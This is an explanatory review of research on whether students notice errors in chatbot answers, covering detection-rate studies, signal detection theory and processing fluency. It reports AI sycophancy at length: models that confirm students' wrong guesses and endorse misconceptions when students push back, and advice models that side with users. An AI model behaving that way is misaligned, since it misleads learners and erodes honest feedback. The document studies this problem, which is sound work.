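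ChatGPT was wrong in 56 conversations. Students followed its advice in 30 of these and did not follow it in the other 26 (46%). In 212 conversations, its advice was correct and addressed the student's question, but students did not follow it in 81 (38%). In 46 of these 81 cases of under-reliance, the student's own answer was wrong.

Students thus ignored wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice, and with so few wrong answers, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. They seem to have been deciding whether to use ChatGPT at all more than judging whether its advice was good. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the students were unfamiliar with the tool and trusted their usual human helpers more. Nearly half used it for only one problem.

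Of the 131 student attempts that followed correct and relevant advice, 66 still ended in a wrong answer. One student, for example, asked for the formula linking heat and entropy and received the right one, which divides the heat by the temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvin.

These counts are rough. GPT-4o, not a person, decided whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the student followed it, and the researchers report that it agreed with human labels in over 85% of the cases they checked. Even a 10% error rate would affect about 30 conversations, a large number compared with the 56 in which ChatGPT was wrong. In 17 of the 30 conversations where students were labelled as following wrong advice, they submitted the right answer. Some of them may have corrected the advice, or the labels may be wrong.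 The students were also using a chatbot that was new to them, which is true of few students now. But in a more recent result from Estonia, students adopted a similar share of wrong suggestions, 52.1%.

### When students know that something is wrong

In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe putting ChatGPT's solutions into exams for a course on electrical power systems at Georgia Tech and telling students to find, explain and correct the errors. This task should have been easier in one respect, because students knew there were mistakes to find.

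In spring 2025 the solution came from o1, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before answering. The problem was to design a circuit to cancel a load's reactive power, an unwanted component that varied between −36 and +60 units. The circuit could cancel it exactly at two points in that range. o1 chose the two ends, which left up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Points a quarter and three quarters of the way along would have left at most 24. The solution also misstated how much would remain and claimed that no better design was possible.

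Of 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. ChatGPT's first choice is natural, and the arithmetic that follows is mostly correct. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know what to do.

An earlier class had done much better on a similar problem. In autumn 2023, GPT-4's solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value that was off by a factor of a thousand. Of the 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors, but only 10 gave a fully correct solution.

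Research on programming from the same period found a middling detection rate. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people, nearly all of them students, to rate the correctness of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The participants had 20 minutes and could search most of the web and run the code. They missed 39% of the wrong answers, a detection rate of about 61%. The result is often cited, but the sample was small and the version of ChatGPT was an early one.

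### The results side by side

| Study | Participants | Task | Told to look for errors? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 statistics learners | Learn and practise with a chatbot, textbook and web search | Yes, to report any they noticed, with a bonus | About 15% of errors reported |
| Zheng and colleagues | 182 university students | Answer quiz problems with GPT-4 | No | 46% of wrong advice not followed (26 of 56) |
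| Talkington and Molzahn, spring 2025 | 30 power engineering students | Correct an o1 solution in an exam | Yes, and told that there were errors | 56% of errors found (50 of 90) |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 people with programming experience | Rate answers to programming questions | Yes, to judge correctness | About 61% of wrong answers identified |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Accept or reject four GPT-5.1 solutions | Yes, to judge each one | 92% of wrong solutions rejected (70 of 76) |

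The last column combines different measures. Pressing a report button, ignoring advice and marking a solution as wrong are all signs that a learner may have noticed an error, but some are more reliable than others. A student can ignore wrong advice without suspecting that it is wrong, for example because they have already solved the problem. An average of the five figures would therefore have no clear meaning.

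### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Psychologists combine the two using signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

Suppose that every answer gives a student some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, since some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The student rejects an answer when suspicion passes a certain threshold. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and the average for right ones, measured in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which *H* is the detection rate and *FA* the false alarm rate:

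d′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. For the engineering students, z(92.1%) is 1.41 and z(21.1%) is −0.80, so d′ is about 2.2. A d′ of zero would mean they couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones at all. With a d′ of 2.2 and no leaning towards accepting or rejecting, a student would judge about 87% of solutions correctly.

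These students were rather quick to reject solutions, though. The same theory has a measure of the threshold, c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)], which is zero for someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting and negative for someone who rejects readily. Here it is about −0.3. Perhaps the students expected errors, since a survey that asks whether AI solutions are correct invites suspicion.

The d′ of 2.2 combines results from 38 people and two subjects, with only one right and one wrong solution in each subject. d′ is about 2.9 for mechanics and 1.7 for electricity and magnetism. Different questions could easily have changed the combined figure.

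If "did not follow" counts as rejection, the same calculation for the field study gives a d′ of about 0.2, meaning that the students' behaviour barely depended on whether ChatGPT was right. For the statistics learners, a detection rate of 15% could reflect good or poor discrimination, depending on how often they also reported correct replies. Their d′ would be 1.3 if they reported 15% of the wrong replies and 1% of the correct ones, but zero if they reported 15% of both.

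### Why most suspicions may be mistaken

When wrong answers are rare, even a good judge of answers can find that many of those they flag as wrong are correct. Half of the solutions in the physics survey were wrong, far more than a student would get from a strong chatbot on ordinary homework. The table below applies the survey's detection and false alarm rates to sets of 1,000 answers with different shares wrong.

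| | Half are wrong | 20% are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the student rejects | 461 of 500 | 184 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Right answers that the student rejects | 105 of 500 | 168 of 800 | 206 of 980 |
| All rejected answers | 566 | 352 | 224 |
| Share of rejected answers that are really wrong | 81% | 52% | 8% |

The student is equally perceptive in every column. But when only 2% of answers are wrong, the student would reject a fifth of the right ones, and these would far outnumber the 18 errors caught. More than nine in ten of the student's suspicions would be mistaken.

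An error rate of 2% is realistic, because the best models of late 2026 incorrectly answer about 2% to 4% of the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam on a single try. Some tutoring tools may do better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five. In one, the draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. The tutors may have missed some errors, and many tutoring messages are questions or encouragement with few facts to get wrong. If those five were the only errors, students who judged like the Duke engineers would reject about 760 sound messages while catching the five.

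How much a false alarm matters depends on what the student does next. A student who checks a textbook loses a few minutes and may learn something. But one who replaces the AI's answer with their own guess loses a correct answer, as happened 46 times in the field study.

Students could reduce false alarms by rejecting an answer only when they are very suspicious, but they would then miss more errors. With d′ still at 2.2, lowering the false alarm rate to 2% would reduce the detection rate from 92% to about 56%. If 2% of answers were wrong, about 37% of rejections would then be justified, instead of 8%. Only a higher d′ improves both rates at once, and that takes more knowledge or better checks.

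If 20% of answers were wrong, a student with the engineers' rates would accept 648 of every 1,000, and only 16 of those (about 2%) would be wrong. If the statistics learners reported 15% of wrong answers and no right ones, the share of wrong answers among those they let stand would fall only from 20% to about 18%.

All these figures are based on the assumption that students would judge answers the same way if errors became rarer, which the survey can't show. Someone who has seen fifty correct answers in a row may well stop looking for errors, and then the detection rate would fall too.

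### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is how much each task focused on judging the answers. The Duke students had to judge every solution before moving on. The statistics learners were also told to report errors, but their main job was to learn the material and finish the problems. Students get even less prompting in ordinary study, and under half say they regularly check what AI produces, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026).

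An experiment on the general public fits this explanation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that researchers asked people about visual details in films, which AI models often get wrong. With AI advice, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 9%, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. The participants were trying to answer questions, not to mark the AI's work, and most seem to have accepted its answers.

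Still, none of the studies compared here tested how prompting affects students. None gave the same wrong answers to similar students and asked only half of them to judge the answers. The physics survey and the statistics experiment also differ in subject, participants, types of error and much else, so the instructions alone can't explain the gap between 92% and 15%.

There is more evidence that prior knowledge helps learners notice errors, though most of it is correlational. In an early study, *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) showed 102 physics students flawed ChatGPT answers and a correct solution written by the researchers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. On two questions about familiar topics, the students rated the correct solution as the most accurate. The third question asked why scraps of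 paper at the bottom of a stirred glass of water gather in the middle, a topic few of them had studied, and they rated one of the flawed answers as highly as the correct solution. The more students thought they knew about a topic, the wider the gap between their ratings of the correct solution and the flawed ones.

Knowledge may help students accept right answers more than it helps them reject wrong ones. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with an AI suggestion, and planted errors in six of the suggestions. Students who rated their programming knowledge more highly rejected fewer good suggestions (a correlation of −0.44). But nothing the researchers measured beforehand, including that rating, AI literacy and general trust in AI, predicted how many bad suggestions a student followed. With 50 students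 and six bad suggestions each, the study could have missed a modest effect. Kabir and colleagues also found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with 12 participants they had little chance of finding one.

The type of error probably matters as well. The Georgia Tech classes suggest that students spot a value that is a thousand times too large more easily than a sensible-looking plan that isn't the best one. The comparison involves different students, circuits and models, so it isn't a clean test. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a later experiment, in which shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic. A reader can find a contradiction within the answer itself, unlike a false fact that fits with everything around it.

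If newer models mostly make the subtler kind of error, students could see fewer mistakes but catch a smaller share of them. The Georgia Tech results are consistent with this, but two classes are too few to establish a trend. The next OpenAI model, o3, came out at the end of the spring 2025 course and got both circuit problems essentially right, so its answers had no errors for a later class to find.

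The effort of checking is the least tested of these explanations. An engineering student can check a short mechanics question in their head, but a statistics learner who doubts a reply has to leave the problem, find the right textbook page and compare the two. Kabir and colleagues observed that their participants often missed errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. But harder checks tend to go with harder questions, and no study here varied the effort while keeping the error the same. An experimenter could give every learner the same wrong reply and place the relevant textbook passage beside it for half of them.

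## Why are the errors hard to notice?

People who are unsure of an answer usually hesitate, speak vaguely or offer to look it up, which warns the listener. A chatbot's false answers often come with no such warning. Students could still check them, but whether they do depends on what they already believe, whether the chatbot's answer supports those beliefs, how they think the chatbot works and how much time they have.

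### Why smooth text seems true

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on white and some in yellow on white. People judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about half the time and the black ones true more often, regardless of whether the statements were true. Wording can have a similar effect. The literature review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than ones that didn't rhyme.

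*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that people have learned from experience that information they take in easily tends to be true. Unkelbach tested this by adding a training phase in which the hard-to-read statements were mostly the true ones. Afterwards, people trusted the harder text more. So the habit can change, but only if people find out which statements were true. Students who never discover that an easy-to-read answer was wrong don't get this training.

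These experiments used single statements and coloured print, which differ from a chatbot's explanation of a topic such as osmosis. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to that in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 301 American adults 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

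Such estimates can go wrong in two ways. They can have poor *calibration*, which means they don't match how often the answers are right on average. If someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and only six are, that person is overconfident. They can also have poor *discrimination*, which means right answers don't get higher estimates than wrong ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions in this experiment. A person who rated every answer at 55% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

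People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and they were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, for which guessing gives 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities and 59% to 60% for people's ratings. The people's result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with 2.2 for the Duke engineers who judged physics solutions. The models' probabilities thus contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers.

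In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a confidence level. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They could use a warning, though, since their confidence fell when a reply began with a statement of uncertainty.

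Steyvers' participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old. The Duke engineers read fluent explanations too, but they caught most of the errors. Fluency probably misleads people most when they have little else to judge an answer by. Doubting the model didn't help Steyvers' participants much. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

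### Students check what surprises them

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), by Shoufan and Esmaeil, describes how 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university say they recognise false answers. Just over half of the 96 usable comments described an impression, most often that the answer seemed illogical or unexpected. The rest described checking the answer, but nearly a third of those checks used the same model, for instance by asking how confident it was. Only about one comment in three mentioned an outside check, such as reading lecture slides or running the code.

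An error doesn't surprise students who already believe it or who have no expectation about the answer. Suppose a student believes that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. If a chatbot says the same, the student accepts the answer and reads on. If it correctly says that they fall at the same rate without air resistance, the student suspects a mistake and checks. A classmate with no opinion about falling objects has no reason to check either answer.

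In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates used chatbots to repair faulty machine-learning programs. One student was sure that a program wasn't overfitting, which means fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored this advice, left the fault in place and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

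Students who know more about a subject have more chances to notice when an answer conflicts with what they know. For *Generative AI as a lab partner*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024) filmed 19 Swedish high-school students doing an experiment in which sound waves hold a small particle in mid-air. The students could consult ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). One group in its first physics course accepted an explanation about an invisible basket that included a comparison to blowing on balls from below. The explanation didn't fit the apparatus, which had speakers both above and below the particle. A group in the most advanced course knew about standing waves. ChatGPT's answer that objects could float both where such a wave is still and where it moves most conflicted with what they thought was happening, so they questioned it further. They found the next explanation confusing and possibly flawed,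 but felt they didn't know enough physics to be sure.

Checking only what looks odd is a sensible way for someone who knows the subject to save effort, but it is least useful to beginners. However, the evidence for this account comes mostly from self-reports and observations of a few students. In the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their own knowledge higher did not follow fewer bad suggestions, which this account would not predict.

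### When the chatbot takes the student's side

Students often include their own guess in a question, as in "Is it 12?" If the guess is wrong and the chatbot says so, the student learns that the two answers disagree. But models can show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that does this may confirm the wrong guess, so the student gets no warning.

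AI models tend to agree with users partly because they are trained on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report that the company traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model may also be more likely to repeat an answer that the student has already typed simply because that answer is in the text the model continues.

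In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured the effect of such guesses by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark. Each model answered every question without a hint, and again with the right answer or wrong ones mentioned as the student's guess. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64% without a hint. It gave C 99% when the student asked whether the answer was C, and D more than 99% when the student was choosing between A and D.

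| Model | Switched to an answer the student mentioned | Switched to some other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

With GPT-4.1-nano, a student's wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right guess raised it by almost as much. Two students who asked the same question could therefore face error rates nearly 30 points apart, with the higher rate for the student who already had the wrong idea. For GPT-4o, the gap was about 8 points. Arvin let the models reply only with a letter, so they couldn't work through the problem first, and newer models might be swayed less by such guesses.

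In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simulated student stated a misconception, the model replied, the student pushed back, and the model replied again. The test used 252 misconceptions from six school and university subjects and three kinds of pushback. The table shows how often the model's second reply endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

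| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Said that their notes or teacher agreed with them | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told that they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave way about 14% of the time overall, but they had different weaknesses. A student who misreads a teacher's notes and cites them may well get an answer that supports the misreading.

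The 14% figure depends on who judges the replies. The same two models first scored all the replies, and GPT-5.2 judged none of its own to be sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci then read the 530 replies on which the two models disagreed and classed 520 of them as sycophantic. They also reread 98 replies that both models had passed, and reclassified 10 as sycophantic. If the rest of the passed replies contain the same share, the true rate is nearer 23%. However, the two researchers may have been strict, since their paper argues that the problem is serious. The rate also applies only to students who argue back, as the simulated students always did.

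The main experiment by Bo and colleagues shows most clearly how sycophancy affects learners. Each of 24 undergraduates tried to repair one program with a chatbot instructed to support the user's beliefs and another with a chatbot that had no such instruction and usually corrected mistakes. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Only the correcting chatbot weakened their mistaken beliefs.

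Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some who saw a difference blamed themselves for asking worse questions. The researchers had made one chatbot unusually agreeable and encouraged students to share their theories with it, so the study can't show how large the effect would be in everyday use. But each student used both chatbots, so differences between students are unlikely to explain the effect.

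A preliminary experiment with an ordinary model points the same way. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults, with an average age of 50, rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios and then discuss the ranking with GPT-4o. On average, for every four additional poor choices in a person's first list, the model's recommendations contained about one more. The more of a person's errors the model repeated, the worse the final ranking was. The user gets the same bad advice even if, as Koyuturk and colleagues note is possible, the model was only reusing items from the conversation and had no tendency to please.

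Sycophancy can also make people trust the chatbot more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) and found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

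In one of three experiments, 800 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies higher and trusted it more. Across the experiments, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

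These results may not carry over to homework, because a quarrel with a friend has no single correct answer. The participants were also adults. In Education Week's *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, Sparks (2026) quotes Lee as saying that the implications could be more serious for children and teenagers, but the experiments did not test this. They do suggest that students can't rely on how honest a chatbot seems to spot its errors, because it seems more honest when it agrees with them.

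### The search engine that fills gaps

When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked the engineering students why language models hallucinate, several described a kind of search engine that looks up the question in a database and makes something up if it finds nothing. Others blamed bugs in the code. These were final-year students in a technical subject, so such ideas are probably at least as common among other students.

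Many chatbots now search the web, and students who think of them as search engines would correctly expect more errors on obscure topics. But they would also expect answers on well-documented topics to be safe, and complete data to eliminate errors. They would not expect a chatbot to miscount letters, misread a diagram, or give wrong feedback on a statistics exercise even when it has been given the correct solution.

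The Swedish students show how such an idea can stop someone from checking. Several of them trusted ChatGPT's formulas because they saw no reason for anyone to put false physics into the training data. One group received two formulas for the speed of sound, the first giving about 2,000 metres per second and the second about 344, which is close to the true value in air at room temperature. A student called Fabian (a pseudonym) preferred the second result but still thought the first formula was probably correct, perhaps with the wrong units. He believed the model was retrieving real physics, so he took the absurd result to mean that the formula applied to something else. He didn't consider that the model could have made the formula up.

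Many of the engineering students had a better understanding. Most of those who offered an explanation pointed to how models generate text, and many of them mentioned that models predict likely words. Even so, the students as a group relied more on impressions than on checks. A student who knows that a model predicts words can expect errors, but that knowledge isn't enough to identify which sentence contains one. The survey didn't test whether students with more accurate ideas caught more errors, so any link between the two is a guess.

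### Checking takes time and attention

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a proper check takes five minutes. A student who checked every answer would spend 250 minutes, more than four hours, for each error found. With an essay due the next morning, most students would skip nearly all the checks, and skipping any single one could be reasonable. Checking only the riskier answers, such as references and readings of diagrams, would take far less time, but the student has to know which answers those are.

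Attention may matter as well as time. Antes and colleagues describe a long dispute about what happens when people read a false statement. In the Cartesian account, readers first understand the statement and then decide whether to believe it. In the Spinozan account, understanding a statement already involves believing it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Gilbert and colleagues tested these accounts in the early 1990s by showing people statements labelled true or false. When a second task kept people busy, they were more likely to remember false statements as true than true ones as false, as the Spinozan account predicts.

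Later researchers have questioned whether people automatically believe what they read. Street and Kingstone found that people no longer leaned towards "true" when they could answer "unsure". Nadarevic and Erdfelder argue that people who forget whether a statement was labelled true or false tend to guess "true", which would produce the same results without automatic belief. Richter and colleagues found evidence that readers check statements quickly while they are still reading, at least when they have the relevant knowledge. Gilbert's participants also had an easier task than students do, because they were told which statements were false and only had to remember it.

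Some students describe being too busy to notice errors. One undergraduate in the debugging experiment said that when "you're so stuck in your head" you follow the same path. Another spent several rounds fixing code that the sycophantic chatbot had supplied for a problem the program didn't have, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Shoufan and Esmaeil also cite a study in which medical trainees judged AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall but only 44% in complex cases. Complex cases require both more knowledge and more attention, so the lower accuracy could reflect a lack of either or both. None of these chatbot experiments compared learners on a tight deadline with learners who had plenty of time, so they don't show how much deadlines matter.

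### Children and sources that have been wrong

Even young children don't believe everyone equally. In a standard experiment in developmental psychology, a child watches two adults name familiar objects, and one makes obvious mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The two adults then give different names for an object the child has never seen. By about age four, children usually side with the adult who named the familiar objects correctly.

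The child can do this only because they already know what a ball is. A fourteen-year-old just learning about the pH scale may have no way to recognise the chatbot's first mistake, so its record still looks perfect. A good record can also mislead. A person who names everyday objects correctly will probably name the next one correctly, but a chatbot's accuracy can vary sharply from one question to the next, as GPT-5.1's did in mechanics. A student who began with the questions GPT-5.1 always got right would reasonably trust its answers to the ones it always got wrong.

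Age probably affects how children picture AI. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research in which, by early adolescence, children began to see AI as something that learns patterns from data, so younger pupils may have less reason to expect invented answers. But immaturity can't be the main explanation for missed errors, because adults aged 18 to 79 did little better than guessing in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. None of these experiments compared children and adults on the same chatbot errors, so it is still unknown whether children do worse.

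### Distrustful students miss errors too

Students who distrust chatbots may still miss their errors. The Swedish students were sceptical before they started. All seven groups said that chatbots were bad at mathematics, and three stressed the need to check facts against other sources. Afterwards, most groups said that the answers had seemed reliable and that they had felt no need to check the theoretical ones. Their doubts about calculations didn't extend to explanations. Kilde-Westberg and colleagues studied very few students, but other evidence also suggests that doubt offers limited protection.

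In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, 12 of the 24 students described real chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user. Knowing about this problem hardly helped them recognise the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. Only four of those 12 had done so, compared with three of the other 12.

Cheng and colleagues tested distrust more directly by giving people identical advice and telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but sycophantic advice shifted their judgements just as much.

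Some students trust chatbots too readily. One undergraduate in the debugging experiment no longer talked to professors or teaching assistants, and assumed that a chatbot would correct any mistake. But in the quiz study by Zheng and colleagues, students often ignored ChatGPT's advice even when it was right, which is hard to explain by excessive trust.

General distrust makes a student more likely to reject answers, but it doesn't raise d′, the measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had a d′ of 0.3. A student with the same d′ who was wary enough to reject half of all right answers would still accept nearly four in ten wrong ones.

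## What do unnoticed errors do to learning?

A student can accept a wrong answer without learning anything false. In the invented exchange about the pH scale, Leila might copy down that one drink is twice as acidic as another, lose a mark and forget the claim. She might instead form a lasting misconception about how the scale works and repeat the mistake in next month's test. Or she might let the chatbot fill in the whole worksheet and learn little about acids, which could happen even if every answer were right.

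Scores on work done with a chatbot show how many wrong answers students write down. To find out whether students have picked up a misconception from the chatbot, researchers have to test them later without it and see whether they repeat the same error. To measure how much learning students lose by letting the chatbot do the work, they also have to look at problems it got right.

In the statistics experiment, learners who encountered planted errors scored far below the control group on practice problems, which they solved with the chatbot at hand. Li and colleagues also report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability. We can't tell from the practice scores alone whether anyone still believed the errors a week later.

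### A trial in which wrong feedback helped

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the statistics experiment. In a preregistered study, they randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked through twelve mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it. The researchers measured learning gain as the change in score on two questions that learners answered before and after each lesson.

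The group with fully accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. The group with wrong feedback also spent more time on the tasks and felt more confused than the group with none. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and perhaps thought harder about the mathematics.

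The trial didn't test this explanation, and one of its results fits it poorly. Learners who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge didn't significantly change the effect on learning. If noticing errors produced the gains, those learners should have gained more. But with about 63 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

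The result for half-wrong feedback is harder to interpret. Steinbach and colleagues report that learners who received it did not do significantly better than those who received no feedback. Perhaps learners whose feedback was always wrong soon stopped trusting it, while those who received a mixture had to judge each message separately. This pattern could also be due to chance, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the two groups differ.

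It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful. Steinbach and colleagues write in their summary that the group with only wrong feedback rated its feedback more useful than the other two groups rated theirs. They also write that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased, which contradicts the first claim. The second claim would fit better with the falling accuracy ratings, but that isn't enough to show which is correct.

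Doing better than no feedback may also be a low standard. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an earlier experiment with 274 people, in which learners without help improved by 1.85%, compared with 17% for those who got help from ChatGPT. Wrong feedback could therefore teach more than no feedback but still less than a good textbook.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues compared people who saw only the correct answer to a problem, people who saw a correct explanation from a language model, and people who saw an explanation with arithmetic errors and a wrong final answer. Those given the flawed explanations learned more than those given only the answer, but less than those given a correct explanation. This makes sense because an explanation with arithmetic errors can still teach the right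 method. If a chatbot finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 0.15 by 80 and gets 14 instead of 12, a student can still learn what to multiply. An explanation that divided 80 by 15 would be much worse because it would teach the wrong method.

### When the error looks like success

The clearest evidence that hidden errors can harm learning comes from a study of a grading program that used a simple statistical model, not a large language model. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what the code did. The program marked each description right or wrong, with about 87% accuracy in ordinary use.

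To produce more marking errors, the researchers rigged the marking on some questions so that every answer counted as right, or every answer as wrong. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions (for example, with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than") without feedback. Some did this in an online survey, and others in an interview where they explained their thinking.

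| What happened after a student gave a wrong answer | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marked it wrong, and the student got the altered question right | 32% | 37% |
| Grader marked it right, and the student got the altered question right | 10% | 28% |
| Grader marked it right, and the student recognised that it was wrong | 4% | 32% |

Sample answers appeared under every mark, so students could have found their mistakes by comparing these with their own answers. In the survey, they typically spent about seven seconds on the feedback when the grader had wrongly marked their answer correct. Interviewees typically spent 26 seconds, recognised far more of the errors and lost less. The 4% is probably too low, because 17 of the 36 survey participants later said they hadn't reported every grading error they noticed.

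Stronger students noticed these errors less often than weaker students and were harmed more by them. The researchers suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers. This is an exception to the idea that knowledge protects learners.

Marking right answers wrong also harmed learning, though less consistently. In the survey, 32% of students got the altered question right after this kind of error, compared with 77% after the grader correctly marked their answer right. The survey had only 19 cases of this error, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. In interviews, the figures were 73% and 78%. Some students had reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count.

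The researchers couldn't randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so they adjusted statistically for differences between students and questions. A sycophantic chatbot that confirms a student's wrong guess gives much the same signal as this grader, but adds an explanation. The researchers didn't test whether the explanation makes the harm greater or smaller.

### Why wrong feedback helps in one study and harms in another

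The most plausible difference between these studies is how visible the errors were. Learners in the mathematics trial rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, so many of them must have noticed something. Learners reported few errors in the statistics experiment and almost none in the programming survey. The gap between the survey and interview results also suggests that visibility matters, but the survey and interviews involved different students, who had volunteered for different things. None of these studies gave similar learners obvious and hidden versions of the same error.

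In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) connect the mathematics trial with research on erroneous worked examples. In that research, students who study and correct wrong solutions can understand a topic better than those who see only correct ones. But teachers who use these exercises normally tell students that the solution is wrong. A chatbot's error is not labelled, so the benefit depends on students finding it themselves.

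Steinbach's learners saw the same questions before and after. Repetition alone can't explain their advantage over the group without feedback, which also saw the questions twice. However, extra time and attention might help learners answer those questions but not new ones. The programming students had to apply the idea to altered code, which is a better test of understanding, though still a narrow one.

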